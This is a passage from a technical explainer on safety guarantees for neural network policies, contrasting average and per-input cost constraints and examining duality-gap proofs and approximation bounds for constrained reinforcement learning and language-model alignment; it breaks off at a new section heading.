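# Guaranteed and achieved per-input safety in neural network policies

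## What it means for a policy to be safe on every input

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives, for each input, a probability distribution over outputs. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through numerical feedback on its behaviour. A robot's controller is a policy that takes in sensor readings and outputs motor commands. A language model is also a policy. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) defines a language model as a map from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a distribution over outputs.

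Researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for policies that perform a task well while keeping some measure of danger under a limit. Some of their training methods come with a proof that the resulting policy respects the limit, but the proof usually assumes that the policy can be any function. The deployed policy is a neural network of fixed size, fitted to finite data by an imperfect optimiser, so the proof alone does not establish whether the network is safe on each input it will receive. Authors also use "safe" to mean several different things, so anyone judging a safety claim must first establish which meaning is intended.

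### Inputs, outputs and costs

For a car that must stay on the road, the input $x$ is the car's state (its position, heading and speed) and the output $y$ is a steering and braking command. A cost $c(x,y)$ is a number that measures how unsafe an output is for an input. For the car, it could be the distance in metres by which the outermost wheel will be beyond the edge line one second later. A cost of −1.5 then means the wheel will be 1.5 metres inside the line, and a cost of 0.2 means it will be 0.2 metres past it. An output is safe when its cost is at most a threshold $d$. We can always make the threshold zero by subtracting $d$ from every cost.

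For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a response. Harm in a text can't be measured directly, so the cost usually comes from a second neural network, called a cost model, which developers train on human judgements. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an influential paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, brought cost functions and thresholds from control into language-model training. In this scheme, a reward model scores how helpful a response is, the cost model scores how harmful it is, and training raises the reward while holding the cost down.

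### From safe on average to safe everywhere

Suppose that inputs arrive according to a distribution $D$, and write $s(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)]$ for the expected cost of policy $\pi$ at input $x$. A claim that the policy is safe can then mean:

1. safe on average: $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[s(x)]\le 0$;
2. safe on a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs: $\Pr_{x\sim D}[s(x)\le 0]\ge 1-\varepsilon$;
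3. safe on almost every input: $\Pr_{x\sim D}[s(x)\le 0]=1$;
4. safe on every input in a set $A$: $s(x)\le 0$ for all $x\in A$.

A training method that imposes the requirement in line 1 uses an average constraint. A per-input constraint requires the policy to meet the threshold at each input separately. Authors also call this kind of constraint pointwise, statewise, per-prompt or critical.

Safety constraints commonly limit the average cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list a limit on expected total cost among the most popular of seven formulations, because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward and the two combine easily. For language models, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) says it is hard to solve the problem with neural networks when every possible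 response must have a cost below zero, so many authors constrain the expected cost instead.

A model can satisfy the relaxed constraint, which limits only the average cost, and still give unsafe responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a language model that answers one prompt with a response of cost −10 and another with a response of cost 5. The average cost is (−10 + 5)/2 = −2.5, which is below zero, so the model is "expected safe". It is not "critically safe", because that requires a cost of at most zero for every prompt-response pair. The paper uses the term "safety compensation" for this effect, in which the negative costs of safe pairs offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. However, an overcautious answer to one user does not help another user who receives dangerous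 instructions.

With the same two costs, the average can stay within the limit even when two thirds of prompts get unsafe responses. If a share $q$ of prompts gets responses of cost 5 and the rest get −10, the average is $5q-10(1-q)$, which is at or below zero until $q$ passes two thirds. Peng and colleagues observed a milder case in practice, in a model whose average cost was already below the threshold although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Everywhere Learning* that the problem is worse with several requirements, because each can hold on average although no region of the input space meets them all. For example, suppose one input has costs −10 and 5 on two requirements, and another has 5 and −10. The average cost is −2.5 on both requirements, but neither input is acceptable because each violates one of them.

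Violations on some inputs can average out only if other inputs have costs below the threshold. If every negative cost is replaced with zero before averaging, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. Peng and colleagues base their training method on this replacement.

A claim about a share of inputs limits how often violations occur, but not how severe they are. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a million prompts a day, the policy can be unsafe on a thousand prompts a day. Hounie and colleagues object that such a constraint permits arbitrarily large violations as long as they stay in a region of low probability. A share claim therefore does not imply the average claim, although it usually sounds stronger. If 99% of inputs have cost −1 and 1% have cost 1,000, the policy is safe on 99% of inputs, but its average cost is 9.01.

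"Almost every input" means all inputs except a set that has probability zero under $D$. A claim about almost every input implies both the average claim and the share claim for every $\varepsilon$, but it is weaker than a claim about every input. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) shows, for small perturbations of an image, that the smallest bound that holds on a given share of cases is at most the smallest that holds on almost all of them, which is at most the smallest that holds on all. Suppose that a language model has cost −1 on 99% of prompts, 2 on the other 1%, and 50 on one string that $D$ never produces. The smallest bound is then −1 for 99% of prompts, 2 for almost every prompt, and 50 for every prompt.

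The difference between safety on almost every input and safety on every input matters more for some systems than for others. If the car's expected cost varies continuously with its state, a violation at one state implies violations at all nearby states. Inside the region that $D$ covers, those states together have positive probability, so a policy that is safe at almost every state there is safe at every one. The guarantee doesn't cover states outside that region, such as icy roads when $D$ describes dry ones. It also doesn't cover strings that $D$ never produces, and an attacker may type one of those into a language model.

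A claim about every input in a set $A$ does not depend on the distribution $D$, so its usefulness depends on the choice of $A$. A certified bound is a proved upper limit on violation that holds for every input in a stated set. Such a bound is of little use if the set is tiny, and when $A$ leaves out inputs that $D$ produces, the bound does not even imply that the policy is safe on most inputs from $D$. The set can also be too large, if it includes inputs on which no policy is safe. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of emergency braking with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². A car at speed $v$ needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so at 20 m/s it needs 40 metres, and no policy can avoid a collision if the obstacle is 30 metres away. Ma and colleagues therefore impose their constraint only on starting states from which some policy is safe. Peng and colleagues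 instead assume that every prompt has a response whose cost is exactly zero, and so has at least one safe answer.

### One input, many possible outputs

All four formulas use the expected cost $s(x)$, and an average over outputs can hide a violation just as an average over inputs can. At a single input, one has to keep apart

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)]\le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)>0]=0.$$

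The formula on the left requires a low expected cost, while the one on the right requires the probability of an unsafe output for $x$, called the per-input failure rate, to be zero. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a response of cost −10 nine times in ten and a response of cost 5 otherwise. Its expected cost on that prompt is −8.5, but its failure rate is 10%, so if a thousand users send the prompt, about a hundred will receive unsafe answers.

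*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the same point about damage over time with a small decision problem. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends both. A policy that goes left exactly five times always does 5 units of damage. A policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step has the same average damage and reward, but its damage exceeds 5 in about 33% of episodes, a probability of $(5/6)^6$, and reaches 20 or more in about 2.6%.

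Researchers who promise safety at each state or prompt do not all define it the same way. Ma and colleagues call a state safe when the expected total cost from that state onwards is within the limit, so a particular drive can still exceed it. Peng and colleagues require every response to be safe. A language model ordinarily gives every token a positive probability, so plain sampling can in principle produce any text, and the failure rate cannot be exactly zero unless another mechanism removes the unsafe outputs. A realistic guarantee is therefore a failure rate of at most some tolerance $\delta$ at each input. Hounie and colleagues similarly require the probability of a refusal to stay above a set level for almost every harmful prompt.

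For the car, "output" has a further ambiguity, because a drive consists of many commands. We can limit the expected number of unsafe steps, meaning steps spent off the road, or the probability of leaving the road at all. Wachi and colleagues show that the first limit implies the second. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, the chance of any unsafe step is at most 1%. The converse is false, because a car that leaves the road on one drive in a hundred and then stays off for 50 steps has a 1% chance of failure but 0.5 expected unsafe steps. For that reason, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate constraints in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

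A percentage in a safety claim can refer to the draw of the input, the output, or the training data. Boero and colleagues combine two of these by requiring that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, the trained predictor meets its constraint on at least a $1-\varepsilon$ share of new data. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, at least 95% of training sets would produce a predictor that is safe on at least 99% of inputs, and there is no assurance for the rest. Summarizing this as "safe with 95% probability" would omit that the 95% refers to training sets and that the predictor may still be unsafe on up to 1% of inputs.

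### The ideal policy and the network

A proof of safety optimises over some collection of policies. When that collection contains all policies, or is otherwise too large for a finite network, it is an idealised function class. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, for instance, let the policy assign any probability distribution over actions to any state. One network architecture can represent only the policies $\pi_\theta$ that result as its weights $\theta$ vary, and these form the parametrised class. The distance between an ideal policy and the nearest policy in the parametrised class is the approximation error. Paternain and colleagues measure it at the worst state: a parametrisation is $\varepsilon$-universal if for every policy $\pi$ there are weights $\theta$ with

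$$\max_{x}\int|\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)|\,dy\le\varepsilon.$$

Universal approximation means that for any target function of a stated kind and any chosen error, there is a large enough network that approximates the function to within that error. It doesn't guarantee that a particular network is large enough or that training will find the right weights.

### Four places where a guarantee can fail

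A safety guarantee for the ideal policy may not hold for a network that cannot represent that policy exactly. Even a small error can make the network unsafe, because the best policy often sits right at the safety threshold. If the fastest safe line through a bend touches the edge of the road, a network that follows it to within a centimetre may put a wheel off the road. Researchers can check for this problem by calculating how much safety a finite network can lose and, for some architectures, by proving that no choice of weights is safe on every input.

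Even a network with enough capacity learns only from the inputs in its data. A policy that is safe on almost every input is, with probability one, safe on every input in a random sample, but a policy that is safe on every sampled input may still be unsafe on others. For example, a driving policy that never encountered a wet bend in training may behave unpredictably on one. According to Hounie and colleagues, whether a model meets a constraint at a given input depends on how hard that input is and how well the training distribution represents it. The assessor therefore has to examine whether safety on the training inputs extends to unseen inputs.

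The optimiser may also fail to reach the policy described in the theorem. Mestres and colleagues prove bounds on constraint violation during training and then run their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they state that the implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The finished network therefore still needs to be examined. One can measure violations input by input after training, prove a property of the trained weights, or build the constraint into the output so that it holds whatever weights the optimiser reached.

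Finally, the cost function may mislabel outputs. Under the formula that Peng and colleagues give for training a cost model, a response with cost zero has a 50% chance of being labeled "unsafe", and a response with cost −0.5, which still counts as safe, has a 38% chance. For their experiments they used an existing open-source cost model. They report that it rated 44% of the responses of Alpaca-7B, an open language model, as safe before any safety training, while OpenAI's GPT-4 rated 24% as safe. The two judges saw different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the gap. No proof about $c$ can reveal an error in $c$, because the proof takes the cost as given. People, or a judge independent of the cost model, can find such errors by reading outputs sampled at each input. Testers can also find them by searching for the worst input and then investigating why the policy failed there.

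## Reading the proof: what it assumes and what it promises

An assessor who reads a safety theorem should look for four things in its statement:

1. whether the constraint limits an average or the cost at each input;
2. whether the policy can be any function or only one that a given network can represent;
3. whether the bound limits the loss of reward or the violation of the constraint;
4. whether the result holds for the final policy or for an average of all the policies that training passed through.

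Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap. Their proof is worth reading closely because, according to Peng and colleagues, several later methods for training safe language models rely on the theorem.

### Putting a price on cost

In the setting of the theorem, a system moves from state to state and collects a reward and a cost at each step. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives step $t$ the weight $\gamma^t$. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total reward of policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ its expected discounted total cost. The problem is

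$$P^\star=\max_\pi V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le 0.$$

The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a price:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V(\pi)-\lambda\,C(\pi),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth. For a fixed $\lambda$, let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. This value is never below $P^\star$, because the best safe policy has $C(\pi)\le0$ and subtracting $\lambda C(\pi)$ cannot lower its score. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes $d(\lambda)$. If $D^\star$ is that minimum, the duality gap is $D^\star-P^\star$.

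Suppose a car has only two policies. The cautious one has reward 0 and cost −1, and the fast one has reward 10 and cost 1. Only the cautious policy meets the constraint, so $P^\star=0$. With multiplier $\lambda$, the cautious policy scores $\lambda$ and the fast one scores $10-\lambda$. The larger of these scores is smallest at $\lambda=5$, where both equal 5, so $D^\star=5$ and the gap is 5. Now suppose the car can also use an equal mixture of the two policies, which has reward 5 and cost 0. The mixture meets the constraint, so $P^\star$ rises to 5 and the gap disappears.

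Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, the policy can assign any distribution over actions to any state, and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires some policy to strictly satisfy the constraints, which here means $C(\pi)<0$.

### Why mixing closes the gap

For a controller, mixing two policies takes some care, because an action at one state affects which states come later. The total reward is therefore not a linear function of the action probabilities, and the problem is not convex in the policy. Paternain and colleagues rewrite it in terms of the occupation measure, which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends at each combination of state and action:

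$$\rho_\pi(x,y)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p^t_\pi(x,y).$$

Here $p^t_\pi(x,y)$ is the probability (or probability density) of being in state $x$ and taking action $y$ at step $t$. Total reward and total cost are both linear in $\rho$, and any mixture of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. For example, suppose one policy spends 30% of its discounted time at a junction and always turns left there, while another spends 10% of its time there and always turns right. An equal mixture spends 15% of its time turning left at the junction and 5% turning right, so the policy that produces it turns left there with probability 15/20, or 75%.

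The proof then runs as follows:

1. Let $P(\xi)$ be the highest reward available when we tighten the limit on cost from 0 to $-\xi$.
2. Take the best policies for two different limits and mix their occupation measures.
3. Because reward and cost are linear in $\rho$, the mixture meets the limit in between and earns the reward in between.
4. The function $P$ is therefore concave, so a straight line can touch its graph at $\xi=0$ and lie on or above it everywhere else.
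5. If that line has slope $-\lambda^\star$, then $\lambda^\star$ is a multiplier for which $d(\lambda^\star)=P^\star$.

Slater's condition ensures that the line is not vertical, so $\lambda^\star$ is finite. It also bounds $\lambda^\star$. If a policy $\bar\pi$ has cost $-m$ with $m>0$, then $\lambda^\star\le (P^\star-V(\bar\pi))/m$. For example, if $V(\bar\pi)$ is 2 units below $P^\star$, the multiplier is at most 4 when $m=0.5$ and at most 2,000 when $m=0.001$. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* assumes that the developer knows an upper bound on this ratio, and suggests a model that refuses harmful questions as a plausible $\bar\pi$.

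The best policy may need to choose randomly between different actions, which many networks can't represent. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the networks commonly used for control mostly output the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. If the best policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, a bell curve fitted to those two actions is centred on the obstacle. For networks that can approximate every policy closely, they also bound the loss in optimal value caused by the approximation.

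A policy that maximises the Lagrangian can be unsafe even when the gap is zero. In the two-policy example, the cautious policy, the fast policy and all their mixtures score 5 at $\lambda=5$, so an algorithm could find the correct multiplier and still return the fast policy, whose cost is 1. Paternain and colleagues also prove that their training algorithm converges, but that result bounds the value $d(\lambda)$ and not how far the returned policy violates the constraint.

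### What the average leaves out

The constraint $C(\pi)\le0$ averages over starting states, actions, random events and time, so satisfying it means only that the policy is safe on average. Discounting also gives later violations less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts only 0.7% as much as the same violation at step 0.

A tight enough bound on the average safety of each step can guarantee safety over a whole run. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) call a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays inside a safe set at all times. They show that a policy for a task with $N$ time steps meets this definition if the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over all steps, is at least $1-\delta/N$. With 100 steps and $\delta=0.05$, that average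 must be at least 99.95%. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most 0.05, so the probability of any unsafe step is at most 5%.

For a task with no fixed end, the guarantee holds only up to a chosen step $T$, and the discounted average must be at least $1-\gamma^T(1-\gamma)\delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the required average is about 99.98% for $T=100$ and 99.9997% for $T=500$. The theorem assumes that a policy this safe exists, which may not be true. Even if it does, the 5% failure limit is an average over starting states, so the policy could fail every time from a rare one.

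### The ideal language model

For language models, the usual problem subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before safety training:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le0.$$

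KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has zero duality gap over unrestricted policies if Slater's condition holds, as shown in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). Occupation measures are unnecessary here because a response to one prompt does not affect which prompt comes next.

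For a fixed multiplier, the best policy has an explicit formula:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big((r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, note that the Lagrangian at one prompt equals $\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. Each multiplier therefore has only one best policy, which rules out ties like the one between the cautious and fast cars.

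Chittepu and colleagues show that the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$ never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a simple search can find the right multiplier. Whenever that multiplier is positive and finite, the optimal policy's average cost equals the threshold exactly, which leaves no margin for errors in the network that approximates the policy.

Even the ideal policy can produce unsafe outputs. Consider a prompt with two possible responses that earn equal rewards. The unsafe one has cost 1 and the safe one has cost 0, the reference model gives the unsafe one with probability 0.1, and $\lambda/\beta=5$. The optimal policy gives the unsafe response with probability

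$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-5}}{0.1\,e^{-5}+0.9}\approx\frac{0.00067}{0.90067}\approx0.00075.$$

If a million people send this prompt, about 750 will receive the unsafe response. Raising $\lambda/\beta$ to 11.6 lowers the probability to about one in a million, but no finite multiplier makes it zero. The expected cost on this prompt, 0.00075, is above the threshold, but negative costs on other prompts can offset it.

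### One multiplier for each input

A single multiplier can also leave very different failure rates on different prompts. The table keeps costs of 1 and 0 but varies the reference model and the rewards. The last column gives the value of $\lambda/\beta$ that would lower each prompt's failure rate to that of the first.

| Reference probability of the unsafe response | Extra reward for the unsafe response | Failure rate at $\lambda/\beta=5$ | $\lambda/\beta$ for a failure rate of 0.075% |
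|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.075% | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5.7% | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | $3\beta$ | 55% | 12.4 |

A per-input constraint therefore needs a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ that depends on the input, and the Lagrangian subtracts $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\lambda(x)s(x)]$, where $s(x)$ is the expected cost at input $x$. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets up a separate dual problem at each point in the response, so the multiplier depends on both the prompt and the text written so far. According to the paper, there is not enough computing power to solve each of these problems iteratively while the model is answering.

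Slater's condition must then hold at each input, which is much harder than having a margin on average. In the example prompt, the safe response has a cost of exactly zero, so no policy has an expected cost below zero and the condition fails. The only policy that meets the constraint never gives the unsafe response, and $\pi_\lambda$ approaches that policy only as $\lambda$ grows without limit. Peng and colleagues argue that, for this reason, a duality gap is very likely under strict constraints. However, the gap can be zero even when Slater's condition fails. If both rewards are zero in this example, the constrained problem and its dual both have the value $\beta\log0.9$, but no finite multiplier attains the dual value.

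A small tolerance restores the condition. If the constraint allows a failure rate of 0.1% at this prompt, the policy that always gives the safe response has a margin of 0.001, and the multiplier becomes finite, with $\lambda/\beta\approx4.7$. Across many prompts, the margins must also all stay above some fixed positive value, because the earlier bound on the multiplier grows without limit if they shrink towards zero on harder prompts.

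For controllers, whether the argument holds depends on which cost the constraint limits at each state. A limit on the expected cost of the immediate action remains linear in the occupation measure, so mixing still works. A limit on the total cost from every starting state can break the argument. In the junction example, the figure of 75% depends on how often each policy reaches the junction from the original mix of starting states. If the car starts elsewhere, the two policies may reach the junction equally often. An equal mixture would then turn left half the time, so no single set of turning probabilities would reproduce the mixture from both starts.

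Peng and colleagues avoid the need for duality by replacing negative costs with zero and multiplying the result by a penalty. In their equivalence theorem, the penalty is chosen after the policy, so any violation can make the penalised loss arbitrarily large. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular finite penalty is enough, but their algorithm caps the penalty.

### Recent proofs and the policies they cover

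One recent proof that allows unrestricted policies comes from Chittepu and colleagues, who leave the language model's weights unchanged. They estimate $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts and use $r-\lambda c$ to choose among complete responses. They describe using the same score to choose each token as a heuristic, because the exact policy would require averaging over every possible continuation. They call their safety constraint soft because it limits only the expected cost.

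*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* bounds both the loss of reward and the violation of an average constraint, and leaves parametrised policies to future work. Its error term grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so no realistic dataset would make the numerical bound informative for a general language model. In practice, the theorem is useful for identifying the sources of error, such as data that covers the relevant responses poorly.

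The bound also applies to a policy drawn at random from the $K$ policies that training produces. Suppose half of these have an average cost of 3 and the other half −3. A random draw has an expected cost of zero, but half the time the developer would deploy a policy that violates the constraint by 3. Developers normally deploy the last policy, which the theorem does not cover. Averaging the weights of the $K$ networks would not help either, because the resulting network does not in general behave like a random draw from them.

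The last policy can be much worse than the average because primal-dual training updates the policy and the multiplier in turn, and the two can circle around the solution without reaching it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a problem in which, in the simplest version, $u$ is updated to maximise the product $uv$ and $v$ to minimise it. The solution is $u=v=0$, but each pair of updates with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. Starting at distance 1 with $\alpha=0.01$, the point after 10,000 steps is 1.65 from the solution, while the average of all the points is within 0.01 of it.

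The same failure appears in their small model of safety training, which has one prompt and two responses. One response earns more reward, but the constraint limits its probability to 0.3. The reference model already gives that response with probability 0.3 and is the optimal policy. Standard training keeps oscillating around this optimum, while a modified method that anticipates the next update converges to it.

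Li and colleagues prove that the modified method's final policy converges to the exact optimum if the policy is unrestricted, and to a neighbourhood of the best policy in the class if it is parametrised. If the distance shrinks by a factor $\rho$ at each step, the remaining error can be up to $2/(1-\rho)$ times a term for sampling and approximation errors, or 200 times when $\rho=0.99$. The bound is on the KL divergence from the optimal policy, so the assessor still has to convert it into a possible violation. If costs lie between −10 and 10 and the average divergence is 0.02, the average cost can exceed the threshold by up to $10\sqrt{2\times0.02}=2$.

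The result for parametrised policies requires Slater's condition to hold within the class, so at least one network in the class must satisfy the constraint by a positive margin. The proof also assumes that every policy in the class gives each response a probability of at least some $p_{\min}>0$, so none of them can have a failure rate of zero on a prompt that has an unsafe response.

Two other proofs for parametrised policies concern the duality gap. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) analyses the gap that arises when a language model can't represent every policy. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, shows that the approximation error of the parametrised class dominates the gap, again under the assumption that some setting of the weights meets the constraints strictly. If the gap is small, the dual problem's optimal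 value is close to the original problem's, but training must still find a policy that achieves this value and meets the constraints.

| Proof | Class of policies | What the result concerns | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | unrestricted | zero gap and a formula for the optimum | ideal optimum |
| Chittepu and colleagues | unrestricted | the multiplier for an average cost limit | ideal optimum |
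| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* | unrestricted | reward loss and average violation | random draw from training |
| *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* | parametrised | duality gap | optimum within the class |
| *ConstrainedSQL* | parametrised | duality gap | optimum within the class |
| Li and colleagues | unrestricted and parametrised | distance from the optimal policy and multiplier | final policy |

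## How much safety a finite network can lose

The zero-gap theorem covers unrestricted policies, and a network of fixed size can only approximate most of them. Paternain and colleagues work out how much value this approximation loses when the class of networks is ε-universal, meaning that it can come within ε of any policy at every state.

The distance between the two policies at a state is the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities (the L1 distance). Suppose the ideal policy always brakes at a state, while the network brakes with probability 0.995 and accelerates with probability 0.005. The distance is then 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. Two policies that never choose the same action are at the maximum distance of 2.

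### How errors build up over time

A car that acts slightly differently at one step may be in a different place at the next, so small errors can accumulate. Let $\Delta_t$ be the L1 distance between the two policies' distributions over states and actions at step $t$. Both cars start from the same mix of states, so $\Delta_0\le\varepsilon$. At a later step, the cars may already be in different states, which contributes at most $\Delta_{t-1}$, because the same physics acts on both cars and cannot push the two distributions further apart. They may also choose different actions in the same state, which contributes at most another ε. Therefore

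$$\Delta_t\le\Delta_{t-1}+\varepsilon\le(t+1)\,\varepsilon.$$

The occupation measure gives step $t$ the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so

$$\int|\rho_\pi-\rho_\theta|\le(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(t+1)\,\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Paternain and colleagues prove this as a lemma. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of ε at each state can become an error of 100ε in the occupation measure.

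The true difference can come close to this limit. Suppose the ideal policy always stays on the road, the network steers off it with probability ε/2 at each step, and a car that leaves the road never returns. At $\gamma=0.99$ and ε = 0.001, the occupation measures differ by 0.095, while the lemma allows 0.1. If the car returned to the road after one step, the difference would be about 0.002. The difference therefore depends heavily on whether the system can recover from a mistake, which ε does not measure.

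### The gap theorem and its constant

Suppose that no reward exceeds $B_0$ in absolute value and no cost exceeds $B$. As before, $P^\star$ is the optimal value over all policies. Let $D^\star_\theta$ be the optimal value of the dual problem when only networks in the class are allowed. The theorem states that

$$P^\star\ \ge\ D^\star_\theta\ \ge\ P^\star-\big(B_0+\|\lambda^\star_\varepsilon\|_1B\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

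The term $\|\lambda^\star_\varepsilon\|_1$ is the sum of the multipliers, one per constraint, for a slightly stricter problem in which every cost limit is lower by $B\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

The upper limit holds because the networks are a subset of the policies, so restricting the choice to them cannot raise the highest Lagrangian at any multiplier. For the lower limit, we fix a multiplier λ and take the policy with the highest Lagrangian. By the lemma, the Lagrangian of the nearest network is lower by at most $B_0\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from the reward plus $\lambda B\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from the cost. Lowering the cost limit by $B\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ would reduce the Lagrangian by exactly $\lambda B\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is why the lower limit uses the problem with the stricter cost limit.

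The printed constant, $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, is correct only for normalised values, which are discounted sums multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Paternain and colleagues define a policy's value as the discounted sum of its rewards, without this normalisation. That sum equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward under the occupation measure, but the proof omits this factor when it applies the lemma. For discounted sums, the bound should contain $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Their later paper, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, has the same constant and omits the same factor.

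The car that never returns to the road shows that the factor matters. Suppose that it earns 1 for each step on which it steers safely, and that the cost limit is loose enough for the multiplier to be zero. There are two actions, and every network in the class gives each of them a probability of at least 0.0005, so ε = 0.001. At $\gamma=0.99$, the ideal policy earns a discounted sum of 100 and the best network earns 95.2, a loss of 4.8. The printed bound on this loss is 0.1, and the corrected bound is 10. On the normalised scale, the loss is 0.048 and the corrected bound is 0.1. The calculations below use normalised values unless they mention discounted sums.

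### How small ε has to be

If normalised values lie between 0 and 1, $B_0=B=1$, and the multipliers add up to 5, the theorem limits the loss of value to $6\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

| γ | Limit on the loss at ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.00017 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.000017 |
| 0.999 | 60 | 0.0000017 |

No policy can lose more than 1 on this scale, so a limit of 6 is vacuous. When rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, we can halve the constant, because any probability the network adds to some outcomes must come from others. This lowers the limit to 3, which is still vacuous.

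The assumed multiplier of 5 is also too low at ε = 0.01. The stricter problem lowers the cost limit by 1, the whole range of values, so in general no policy meets it and the multiplier is infinite. Suppose instead that the safest policy has a margin of 0.2 and earns no reward. Slater's condition then bounds the original problem's multiplier by 1/0.2 = 5. At ε = 0.001 and $\gamma=0.99$, the stricter problem lowers the cost limit by 0.1, half of the margin. The multiplier can then be as large as 10, which raises the bound on the loss from 0.6 to 1.1. At ε = 0.000017, the cost limit falls by only 0.0017, so the multiplier barely changes.

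Paternain and colleagues do not assume that the class contains a network that meets the constraints. They point out that if it doesn't, no policy can meet the stricter limits either, because the network nearest to such a policy would meet the original ones. In that case the multiplier is infinite, and the theorem is true but uninformative. By the same argument, if some policy keeps its average cost below the threshold by at least $B\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, then some network in the class satisfies the average constraint.

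The rule is much harder to use with a separate constraint for each state. We can write such a constraint by counting the cost only when the car is in that state. If no policy spends more than a thousandth of its discounted time in any one state, the margin on each constraint is at most 0.001. With $\gamma=0.99$, the stricter problem lowers every limit by 100ε, so the theorem is uninformative unless ε is below 0.00001.

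The optimiser adds further error. Paternain and colleagues analyse a training method that uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier, then adjusts the multiplier. Suppose discounted sums range up to 100, the multiplier starts at 0 and should reach 5, and each adjustment uses a step size of 0.0002. The theorem then guarantees that, within 62,500 adjustments, the dual value will be at most 2 units above $P^\star$, plus whatever the reinforcement learning algorithm falls short by. Each adjustment requires its own training run. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that this may require too much computation, and describe the common alternative of updating the policy and the multiplier in parallel.

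### What ε allows at a single input

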